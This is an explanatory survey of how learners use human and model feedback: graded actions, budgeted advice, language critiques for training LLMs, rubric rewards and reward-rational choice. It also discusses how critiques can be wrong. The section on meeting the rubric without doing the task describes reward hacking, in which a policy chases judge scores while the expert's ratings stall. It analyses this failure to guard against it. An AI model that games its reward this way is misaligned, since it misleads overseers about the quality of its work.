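Knox and Stone's **TAMER** treats a grade as a complete judgement of the action. It fits a function that predicts the grade a person would give each action in each state. Knox and Stone found that such grades work best with a discount factor of zero, which makes the learner ignore future grades. If the owner gives 1 point for every step along any of the three routes, and the robot adds up its future grades, route C earns 8 points for its eight steps and route B only 6, so the robot chooses the slower route. With a discount factor of zero, it picks the action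 with the highest predicted grade.

**COACH** treats a grade as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. For example, if the robot chooses between routes A (−7) and C (−8) equally often, its average return is −7.5, and the owner may well praise it for taking A. Once it usually takes B (−6), she will probably criticise the same choice. TAMER would try to fit one grade to both judgements. COACH instead uses each grade f when it arrives to change the policy's parameters w:

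w ← w + αf∇ ln π(a|s)

Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the graded action more likely. In a softmax policy with one parameter per action, praise raises the action's parameter by αf(1 − π). Praise for an action the robot takes 90 percent of the time therefore raises that action's parameter a ninth as much as the same praise for an action it takes 10 percent of the time.

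**Advise**, the algorithm in Griffith and colleagues' paper, treats each grade as a label that says whether the action was right, and assumes that the label is correct with probability C. If an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, the labels have probability Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ if the action is best and (1 − C)ʳCʷ if it isn't. With even odds beforehand, the probability that the action is best is

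C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w

For a teacher who is right 80 percent of the time, two more approvals than disapprovals give a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent, that the action is right. Only the difference between the counts matters, so 12 approvals and 10 disapprovals give the same probability as 2 and 0.

This calculation covers only one action. If exactly one of several actions is best, each gets a weight of (C/(1 − C))^Δ, which is 4^Δ for this teacher. If route B has two net approvals and nobody has graded A or C, B gets a weight of 16 and the others get 1 each, so the probability that B is best is 89 percent. The robot then multiplies these weights by the probabilities from its own experience. If those are 60 percent for A, 30 percent for B and 10 percent for C, it chooses B 87 percent of the time.

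Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. The table shows the Pac-Man results over 300 episodes. Each figure is the gain over learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Method | Perfect labels for every action | Every action, 55% correct | 1 action in 10, all correct | Half of actions, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
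| Advise | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Action biasing (fourth formula above) | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Control sharing (sometimes follows the teacher) | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Labels that are correct 55 percent of the time are little better than coin tosses. Advise gives them almost no weight, while the other methods give them as much weight as perfect labels and do worse than a learner with no teacher. The comparison favours Advise, however, because it was given the teacher's true reliability, while the other methods were tuned only for perfect labels. The researchers also tested Advise with wrong estimates of a teacher who was 80 percent reliable. With an estimate of 55 percent, it learned about as slowly as without a teacher. An estimate of 100 percent sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that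 overestimating reliability can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

All three methods assume that a grade refers to something the learner has already done. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that when praise and criticism were the only signals available, people also used them to steer future actions. For example, an owner may say "good" as the robot turns towards the right door, to encourage it to go through. An algorithm that credits the last action will learn that turning was good, even if the robot turned too far. Learning improved significantly when people had a separate way to give guidance. An interface that collects grades should therefore include a way to suggest the next action, even if the designer only needs the grades.

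### A limited number of tips

Nobody can advise a learner at every step. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied when to give advice by having a trained program teach another program that was learning the same game. The teacher could suggest an action only a fixed number of times. It measured the importance of a state by how much the choice of action mattered there:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

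With weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, the three routes are worth −7, −6 and −8, so the importance of the starting point is 2. When all available actions are worth the same, the importance is zero and advice would be wasted.

| Strategy | When the teacher gives a tip |
|---|---|
| Early advising | At every step until the tips run out |
| Importance advising | When the importance of the state reaches a threshold |
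| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student announces a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher predicts a wrong action |

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice only 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the student trained for up to 1,000 games. Well-timed advice still clearly sped up learning. Correcting the student's mistakes worked best, and giving advice when the teacher predicted a mistake was usually next best. Predictions were less useful in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. There the teacher predicted the student's action correctly only about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

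A student could also outperform its teacher. Some of the Pac-Man programs used a simpler description of the game and never averaged more than about 2,600 points, while others could reach 3,800. Weaker programs acting as teachers still helped stronger students learn faster when they corrected or predicted the students' mistakes, and the students later outscored them. The teachers' limits did not hold the students back because the students treated advice as lucky exploration and did not copy the teachers' policies.

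These teachers had accurate Q-functions, which a human adviser lacks, and Torrey and Taylor reported results for the best of ten thresholds in each pairing. Gains from human advice may therefore differ in size. Correcting mistakes probably still has an advantage when the teacher is a person, because that advantage doesn't depend on the teacher being a program. A household robot could announce "turning right" a second before it moves, so that the owner needs to speak only when she disagrees.

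The learner can also decide when to ask. In earlier work on apprentice learning, a student asked for advice whenever its confidence was low. It measured confidence by applying the formula for I(s) to the Q-function it was still learning. But a small gap between the Q-values can mean either that the student doesn't know which action is best or that the choice makes no difference, so a student using this rule will sometimes ask about choices that don't matter.

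### Wrong advice

The last of the five steps, judging the advice, usually means checking it against the reward. RATLE does this through ordinary training, which can weaken a bad rule. Torrey, Walker and colleagues turned what a program had learned in one task into advice for a related task, and their learner could also refine or discard the advice after further experience. Reducing β over time is cruder, because good advice fades as quickly as bad. In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the weight fell by the same amount after every episode and reached zero after 30,000 episodes.

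Checking advice against the reward only makes sense if the reward is right. If the designer left the rug out of the reward, the owner's rule "go round the rug" adds two steps and earns the robot no extra reward. Training will then remove the rule as a mistake, even though the owner gave it because the reward was incomplete. The designer therefore has to decide whether the advice or the reward takes priority. If the advice is only meant to speed up learning, the reward should be able to override it. If the advice covers something the reward leaves out, the designer should add it to the reward permanently or enforce it as a constraint.

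Without a trusted reward, the learner can only check the teacher's labels for inconsistency. Frequent contradictions between labels for the same action suggest that C is low, and Griffith and colleagues propose estimating C during training. But this check can't detect a teacher who is consistently wrong. Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that random errors change some labels before they reach the learner. If a teacher with an assumed reliability of 80 percent approves the same bad action ten times, Advise calculates odds of about a million to one that the action is best.

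This matters more if the adviser is a language model, which can label actions far more often than a person but is likely to repeat its own mistakes, as with comparisons. If the learner counted repeated labels from one adviser on the same action as a single label, the odds would stay at 4 to 1, which the learner's own experience can still outweigh.

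## Using advice given in words to language models

If a user tells a chatbot "your summary leaves out the price", the chatbot can usually fix the summary at once. It has already learned from text how such words relate to writing, so designers don't have to build the grounding that a robot needs for "stay off the rug". However, the correction only affects that conversation. The user could add it to every later prompt, but Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, point out that as corrections pile up, prompts become long and expensive and it gets harder to tell which corrections apply. The alternative is to change the model's weights.

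*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language that defines a task, language that guides a single answer, and language used to train the model's weights. Developers can train the weights by having the model imitate its corrected answers, using the corrections during reinforcement learning, or turning written rules into a reward. In most recent experiments another language model writes the criticism, so the results may not hold for human critics.

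### Imitating the corrected answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarise Reddit posts, and hired experienced annotators to describe each summary's most important fault in free text. The same model then generated five revisions of each summary from the post, the original summary and the criticism. The researchers asked the model whether each revision was better and incorporated the criticism, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

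Human evaluators compared the results with summaries that people had written. The fine-tuned models learned from 5,000 examples each.

| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
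| Fine-tuned on revisions, then best of 64 by a reward model | 50.8% |

The advantage of revisions over human-written summaries is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. A reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons did better than any of the fine-tuned models when it picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-trained GPT-3, but GPT-3 had to generate all 64 for each post. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best, although the figure in the last row comes from a separate evaluation.

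Some of the improvement came from revision alone. Evaluators preferred the revision to the first summary 59 percent of the time when the model revised without criticism, 64 percent when it had criticism, and 69 percent when it also chose the best of five revisions. Even these chosen revisions addressed the annotator's main point only 57 percent of the time.

Human feedback can also be hard to evaluate. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without people's feedback. The larger revising model's revisions scored higher without feedback, which the paper attributes to a problem in the evaluation. It also found that feedback led to a larger share of changes in substance rather than style. An automatic judge that favours polished writing might miss such changes.

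### Learning to do without the critique

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the whole exchange, in which it answers, receives a critique and answers again. But this mainly teaches the model to use critiques, and users want a good answer the first time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods for improving the first answer. In the experiments, a language model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and one with 8 billion learned from them.

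The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give its second answer without seeing the critique. Let x be the prompt, y₀ the first answer, c the critique and y₁ the second answer. The update follows

(R(y₁) − b) ∇ ln π(y₁|x)

where R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first answers to the same prompt. Suppose that one of four first answers is right, and that all four second answers are right. GRPO would normally subtract the average of the second answers, which is 1, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from four good corrections. Subtracting the first-answer average of 0.25 gives each of them an advantage of 0.75.

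The model wrote y₁ with the critique in its prompt, so an exact calculation would also multiply each update by π(y₁|x)/π(y₁|x, y₀, c). This ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token were 2 percent less likely without the critique, a 500-token answer would have a weight of 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and a few answers with unusually large weights would dominate training. Song and colleagues left the ratio out. This biases the updates, but it made training more stable and gave better results than clipping the ratio.

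In the second method, the model is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and also learns to predict the critique from the prompt and its own answer. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to get one success, but it can learn from the critique of every failed attempt. Song and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical setting, that predicting critiques can train internal features that rare rewards hardly affect.

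The table shows the quality of the first answer, given without a critique. The writing scores are out of 10 and come from model judges.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward and critiques, ordinary training | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
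| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Ordinary training on the whole exchange usually improved the first answer only slightly, though Binary Matrix is a clear exception. Both new methods helped most on the puzzles and stories, where test problems closely resembled the training problems. Gains in mathematics were smaller. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of three percentage points is about one more problem solved.

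To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both tasks they tried. But *Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that models trained on rewards could solve some problems they had failed in all four attempts when they were told only that an answer was wrong and asked to revise it. They could also solve some with model-written critiques that went through the solution step by step.

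A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own answers when no outside critic is available. Song and colleagues let it do this for up to five rounds. Its answers improved, but the gains levelled off after the first few rounds.

### Using critiques to guide exploration

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A critique can help the model produce a right answer to add to the group. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents one version of this idea, called GOLF. It collects all the failed answers to a prompt and their critiques, and asks the model for a new set of answers based on them. If all the original answers were wrong but one of the new ones is right, the new one replaces a wrong answer in the group.

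With four answers, for example, the rewards change from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 1. The mean is now 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25 (GOLF does not divide by the standard deviation). GOLF also trains the model to write the revisions, so that later ones improve.

The new answer may contain tokens that the model would rarely write without the critiques. Let u be a token's probability without the critiques divided by its probability with them. An ordinary update would change the token's log-probability in proportion to u, so a token with u = 0.01 would get a hundredth of the update that a token with u = 1 gets. GOLF replaces u with u/(u + 0.1), which makes the update proportional to 0.1u/(u + 0.1)². This is about 0.083 for both tokens, so the model can learn the first as readily as the second.

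Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on open-ended chat and writing. One 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques and gave the rewards, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training signal | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Rating based on a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
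| Comparison, plus critiques of single answers | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

GOLF's large gain on Llama depends heavily on one figure, a length-adjusted win rate of 69.7 percent on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The unadjusted win rate was 53.4 percent. Without the adjusted figure, GOLF's lead over training with critiques of single answers falls from 9.3 points to 5.9. The lead of about 2 points on Qwen is probably a better guide to what the method adds.

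In mathematics, the critiques used the known correct answers. Qwen solved 58.5 percent of AIME 2024 problems with GOLF, compared with about 55 percent with either plain GRPO or critiques of single answers. In programming, the feedback was error messages and failed tests, and accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO.

Removing the critiques lowered the open-ended scores by 18.9 percent, and removing the other failed attempts lowered them by 12.2 percent. In mathematics the other attempts mattered slightly more, perhaps because a wrong solution often contains correct steps. Huang and colleagues also found that adding a corrected answer to every group worked less well than adding one only to the groups that needed it.

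*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea outside chatbots, to a system that recommends products. Recommending finance books to a fantasy reader can get the same low reward as recommending fantasy books she has already read, but the two mistakes need different corrections. A language model therefore played the shopper, using a real shopper's past ratings and reviews, and wrote a review of each recommendation. Training the system on recommendations revised in response to these reviews improved its accuracy on three sets of Amazon reviews, though all the feedback came from a model rather than from shoppers.

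### Turning principles and rubrics into a reward

A person can also write general principles and leave a model to apply them to each answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first stage, the model criticised its own answers according to a principle, revised them and was then trained on the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues describe this stage as their own method with feedback written by a model. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model's choices provided the labels for harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

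A rubric is more specific than a principle because it lists criteria for a particular task or even a single prompt. For a travel plan, it might give 5 points for staying within the budget, 3 for realistic journey times and 2 for including a museum. A plan that stays within the budget and includes a museum scores 7, and one that has realistic journey times and includes a museum scores 5. The scores can serve directly as rewards, or a developer can record that the first plan is better and train on the comparison. The judge can also read the rubric and give one overall rating instead of scoring each criterion, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

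Developers have used rubrics written by people and by models. Much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, including the report on Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote a rubric for each prompt and another applied it. Using the rubrics raised the average score by about 4 points over using ratings made without a rubric, but did only as well as comparing answers with a reference answer. No people took part in the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how rubrics compare with human preferences.

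### Correcting the judge during training

A judge with a fixed rubric keeps the same blind spots throughout training, so Ye and Benton kept updating their judge. Besides the short-story experiment described earlier, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Haiku also served as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the expert. Models therefore wrote all the feedback in both experiments. The expert wrote a long critique of each answer before scoring it out of 100.

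Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The percentages below are shares of these gains.

The researchers first tried changing only the judge's prompt. The expert's model read ten answers with the expert's and the judge's assessments of each, then wrote a rubric to bring the judge closer to the expert. For the stories, they produced 20 rubrics at a time, kept the three that agreed best with the expert and averaged their scores. This achieved up to 35 percent of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert judgements. For the plans, rubrics also achieved about 35 percent, but this was no improvement on the original prompt, which had achieved 39 percent when training stopped before the expert's scores fell.

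Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

| Task | Expert judgements before training | Added at each update | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on a small number of story critiques made the judge agree less with the expert. Even the smallest story schedule needs 7,500 critiques after three updates, which would take human experts 1,250 hours at ten minutes per critique.

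The judge learned as much from the expert's written critiques alone as from critiques and scores together, achieving about 80 percent of the possible gain either way. In the version without scores, the judge was given the expert's critique while it graded a story. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to write the remaining ones without seeing it. Training on critiques alone could suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to score it consistently.

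The experiments did not include a reward model trained on pairwise preferences. The nearest comparison is the less robust judge described earlier, which learned from the expert's scores but not the critiques. That judge also gave its scores without writing out any reasoning first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the reasoning. It also doesn't show whether critiques would work better than the same number of preferences.

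### Corrections applied everywhere

Suppose a user says, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model trained on this sentence may also drop emojis from the user's messages to friends. Stephan and colleagues found this problem both with existing training methods and when they put the feedback in the prompt instead. Training methods that made the model follow the feedback better where it applied also changed its behaviour more elsewhere.

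Their remedy, called C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of prompts:

- **Relevant prompts** are ones where the feedback applies, such as a request for an email to the boss.
- **Near misses** look similar but should get the usual answer, such as a request for a message to a friend.
- **Unrelated prompts** come from an existing dataset.

GPT-4 writes the first two sets. The model being trained answers every prompt as usual, and also revises its answers to the relevant ones to follow the feedback. Training then uses the loss

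DPO loss on relevant prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on near misses

The DPO term makes the revised answers more likely than the originals. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train the model to repeat its original answers wherever the feedback does not apply.

Stephan and colleagues also worked out what the DPO term would produce with unlimited data. If π⁻ is the original model and π⁺ is the same model when asked to revise, the best policy is

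π\* ∝ (π⁺ / (π⁻)^(1−β))^(1/β)

For example, suppose the original model puts emojis in 80 percent of emails to the boss, and revision cuts this to 10 percent. With β = 1, the trained model also uses emojis 10 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, it uses them 0.3 percent of the time, because training exaggerates the difference between the two sets of answers. With β = 2, it uses them 40 percent of the time.

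Stephan and colleagues tested feedback written by people and by GPT-4. With both, models trained with C3PO followed the feedback about as well as a model given it in the prompt, and overgeneralisation fell by 30 percent. Models generated all the training examples, so people only had to write a sentence of feedback. But GPT-4 then determines where the feedback applies, and it may have to guess. For example, someone who asks for formal emails to her boss may also want formal emails to clients.

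### Following wrong critiques

A model may also follow a critique that is wrong, so a critic that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. Suppose a model's first answers are right 60 percent of the time. The critic flags half of the wrong answers and the model fixes half of those, which gains 10 percentage points. But the critic also objects to 10 percent of the right answers, and the model makes them wrong, which loses 6 points. The net gain is 4 points. If the first answers were right 90 percent of the time, the same critic would gain 2.5 points and lose 9, for a net loss of 6.5.

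Training on the revisions makes mistakes in the criticism permanent. Scheurer and colleagues' procedure carries this risk because it favours revisions that incorporate the criticism. If an annotator wrongly asked for a date to be changed, the revision with the wrong date could score highest. When the critic is a model, it may also share the blind spots of the model it criticises, which Tayal and colleagues note makes self-correction worse. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which provides human-written feedback and edits, warns that models without special training may not give effective feedback.

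The simplest protection is to score the revision as an answer to the original prompt and ignore whether it followed the critique. Song and colleagues do this, and usually end the exchange once an answer is right, so that further critiques can't lead the model to change it. GOLF requests revisions only for failed answers and adds only successful revisions to the group. These protections work well when a program can check the answer. But in GOLF's open-ended tests, the same model wrote the critiques and gave the rewards, so it could suggest a bad change and then reward it.

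It is harder to protect a model from the critic's errors when it is trained to predict critiques. The model learns to reproduce whatever the critic wrote, and the reward for the answer does not correct that part of the training.

### Meeting the rubric without doing the task

A rubric can only reward what its author thought to include. If it gives a story points for sensory detail, a policy could earn all of them by putting a smell in every sentence. The travel plan could earn its 2 points by including a museum that is closed that day.

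Ye and Benton saw signs of this problem in the short-story experiment. After the first new rubric, the judge's scores soon came close to the maximum, while the expert's scores stopped improving. Even after an update, the judge generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start of training. Choosing the examples on which the judge and the expert disagreed most did not produce better rubrics than choosing at random.

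Ye and Benton also tested each fine-tuned judge by using it to train a new story writer from the beginning. Training with the judge that had seen only critiques of the original model's stories did not produce the full gain. Training with the second- and third-round judges did; these had learned from critiques of stories by a policy trained to score well with an earlier judge.

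## What a preference tells the learner and what advice tells it

The robot's owner can steer it onto route B by picking B over A or by saying "keep off the rug". Both may have the same result in this room, but the robot can draw different conclusions from them, which matter once the room changes.

### One formula for both signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every human signal as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people tend to choose the option that leads to the highest reward, with some mistakes. To use the idea, a designer has to specify the options and the grounding of each one. The probability that a person chooses option c is then

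P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

R(c) is the average return of the behaviours that c stands for, the sum runs over every available option c′, and β is the person's reliability. If β is very large, the person never errs, and her choice constrains R(c) to be at least as high as R(c′) for every other option.

In a comparison, the options are the two clips and each clip stands for itself, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With language, the options are all the sentences the person might have said, and each sentence stands for every behaviour consistent with it, usually with equal probability. The formula even covers signals that hardly look like choices, such as switching a robot off. The person chose to stop the robot rather than let it carry on, so whatever it was about to do must have been worse than standing still.

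Comparisons have an advantage over language because the learner knows exactly which options the person was choosing between, whereas with language it has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. The calculation is also harder, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that practical versions may rely on a finite number of states, linear reward functions or sampling.

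### "Keep off the rug"

Route A has a return of −4w₁ − 2w₂, route B has −6w₁ and route C has −8w₁. If the owner never errs and picks B over A, then −6w₁ ≥ −4w₁ − 2w₂, so w₂ ≥ w₁, which means she minds a step on the rug at least as much as a step of delay.

Now suppose she says "keep off the rug" when she could have said "take the shortest route". The shortest route is A. Routes B and C both keep off the rug, and if the robot gives them equal probability, her advice is worth −7w₁ on average. The constraint is now −7w₁ ≥ −4w₁ − 2w₂, so w₂ is at least 1.5 times w₁.

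The sentence reveals more than the comparison only if the robot assumes that the owner was willing to risk the slow route C to protect her rug. She accepted no such risk if she expected the robot to choose B. If the robot instead takes the sentence to mean "use the best route that keeps off the rug", the sentence stands for B alone, and w₂ again only has to be at least w₁.

The same thing happens when people make mistakes. Suppose that β is 1 and the robot starts with three sets of weights that it considers equally likely:

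| Weights | Before any signal | After B over A | After "keep off the rug", read as B or C with equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 | 33.3% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 | 33.3% | 36.9% | 31.8% |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 | 33.3% | 49.5% | 60.6% |

What the robot learns also depends on the list of alternatives. Suppose the owner could also have said "take the short way round", which stands for B alone and is worth −6w₁. On the equal-chance reading, a speaker who never errs would say "keep off the rug" instead only if w₁ were zero. The robot would conclude that she doesn't mind delay, when she may just not have thought of the other wording.

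Pragmatic reasoning, which means considering what else a speaker could have said, can also prevent mistakes. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A robot that reasons pragmatically will not stand still, because if the speaker had wanted it to do nothing, she would have said so.

### The reason behind a choice

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information. A sentence chosen from 25 possibilities can carry up to 4.6 bits (log₂ 25), though the learner gets less if it is unsure what the sentence means.

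A comparison leaves out, among other things, the reason for the preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can predict every answer from colour alone, and it will then score a small red box higher than a large blue one. More comparisons of the same two boxes won't correct this, but adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" can.

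One method collects a short reason with each preference. It splits the model's representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the reason and a part unrelated to it, and trains the model to explain the preference mainly with the first part. In simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the baselines when the test conditions changed, and policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. The method still uses the preference because language is often vague, as when a reason says "large enough" without specifying a size.

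### A longer way round

Suppose the owner moves the robot to a room where the direct route still takes four steps, two of them on a rug, but the only route around the rug takes 12. With the weights fitted earlier from twenty comparisons, w₁ = 1.10 and w₂ = 1.79, the direct route has a return of −7.98 and the detour −13.2, so a robot with this reward drives over the rug. A robot that treats "keep off the rug" as a rule takes the detour.

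The detour is better if −12w₁ > −4w₁ − 2w₂, that is, if w₂ is more than four times w₁. So the rule gives the better result if the rug is an antique or the robot's wheels are muddy. The fitted reward does better if the owner only wanted the robot to go round when the detour was nearly as quick, or if the robot is bringing her medicine.

The two mistakes can reduce the return by different amounts. With w₁ = 1 and a true w₂ of 1.5, following the rule gives a return of −12 instead of −7, a loss of 5. If the true w₂ is 10, crossing the rug gives −24 instead of −12, a loss of 12. If these are the only two possibilities, the robot should take the detour whenever it assigns a probability above 29 percent to w₂ being 10.

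As evidence, the preference and the advice are both consistent with a ratio of 2 or of 20, so neither determines whether the robot should go round the rug. The robot goes round it only because somebody decided to treat the advice as a rule.

More comparisons in the first room might not help either. If the owner never errs, she ranks the routes B, C, A whether w₂ is 3 or 30 times w₁. Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends choosing environments that reveal different things about the reward. In the room with the long detour, one comparison of the two routes would show whether w₂ is above or below four times w₁.

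Larian and colleagues also compared how far different signals narrow down the reward. Demonstrations did best when there were only five queries of each kind, because one demonstration implies that the chosen behaviour beats many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons did best, because people can compare any two trajectories, including poor ones that nobody would demonstrate. They did not study language, so we can't tell from their results how many comparisons would convey as much about the reward as one sentence.

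### When to instruct and when to describe

Advice can name an action or describe what matters. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when each is more useful, using a mushroom-picking game. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 point and stripes subtract 1, while red colouring and a solid surface make no difference. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the learner picks one without knowing what the colours and textures are worth.

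An instruction names a kind, such as "take the spotted red one". If that kind is missing, a learner that takes instructions literally picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The speaker sees the first patch but not the later ones. If the learner will visit H patches in total, the speaker values a message at

(1/H) × reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a future patch

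The horizon, H, is how long the learner will act on the message. When H is 1, the speaker can name the best mushroom in front of the learner, who then earns 1.75 points on average across the 84 possible patches. But any one kind of mushroom appears in only a third of patches, so even with "take the spotted green one", which names the best kind, the learner earns only 0.75 points per future patch. With "Green is +2", the learner earns about 1.3, because about three quarters of patches contain something green.

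Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect speaker with horizons from 1 to 10. Instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. At long enough horizons, speakers who could use both used only descriptions. With three mushrooms to choose from, descriptions were nearly as good as instructions even at a horizon of 1. The advantage of instructions grew when patches contained more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

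They then asked people to advise imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed the checks. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. Nearly everyone used both kinds of advice, but participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others.

The researchers gave these messages to learners that interpreted them in different ways. In a further test, the learners also learned from their own choices. Regret here is the total reward a learner loses by not always picking the best mushroom.

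| How the learner read the message | Average reward in a future patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| As advice for one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| As advice for four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knowing the true number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferring the number from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every learner except the literal one reasoned about why the speaker had chosen the message. When the learner treated an instruction such as "take the spotted red one" as a clue to what the speaker valued, and also inferred the horizon, its future reward rose by 0.42. The same reasoning lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07, since descriptions already state what matters.

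The conditions favoured advice. Participants had learned the value of every feature, chose their messages from menus, and knew that the learner would understand them. The task also needed no planning, because each choice was independent of the others. The experiment supports describing over instructing when a learner will act alone for some time, but it didn't compare either with preferences.

### From exploration to control

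Najar and Chetouani arrange teaching signals on an exploration-control spectrum. At one end, the learner finds everything out by trial and error. At the other, the teacher controls what it does. In the room, the spectrum looks like this:

| Signal | Example | What the robot still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| None from a teacher | The robot has only its reward | Which of the three routes is best |
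| Evaluative feedback | "Wrong", after route A | Whether B or C is right |
| Correction | "You should have taken B", after route A | Nothing, but it had to make the mistake first |
| Guidance | "Try B or C" | Which of the two is better |
| Instruction | "Take B" | Nothing, though it can still disobey |
| Demonstration | The owner steers it along B | Nothing, and it cannot disobey while she steers |

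Preferences are a form of evaluative feedback and belong near the exploration end. Someone or something must produce both routes before the owner can compare them. Teaching at the control end depends less on chance but requires more effort from the teacher, especially in a demonstration, where she has to concentrate throughout.

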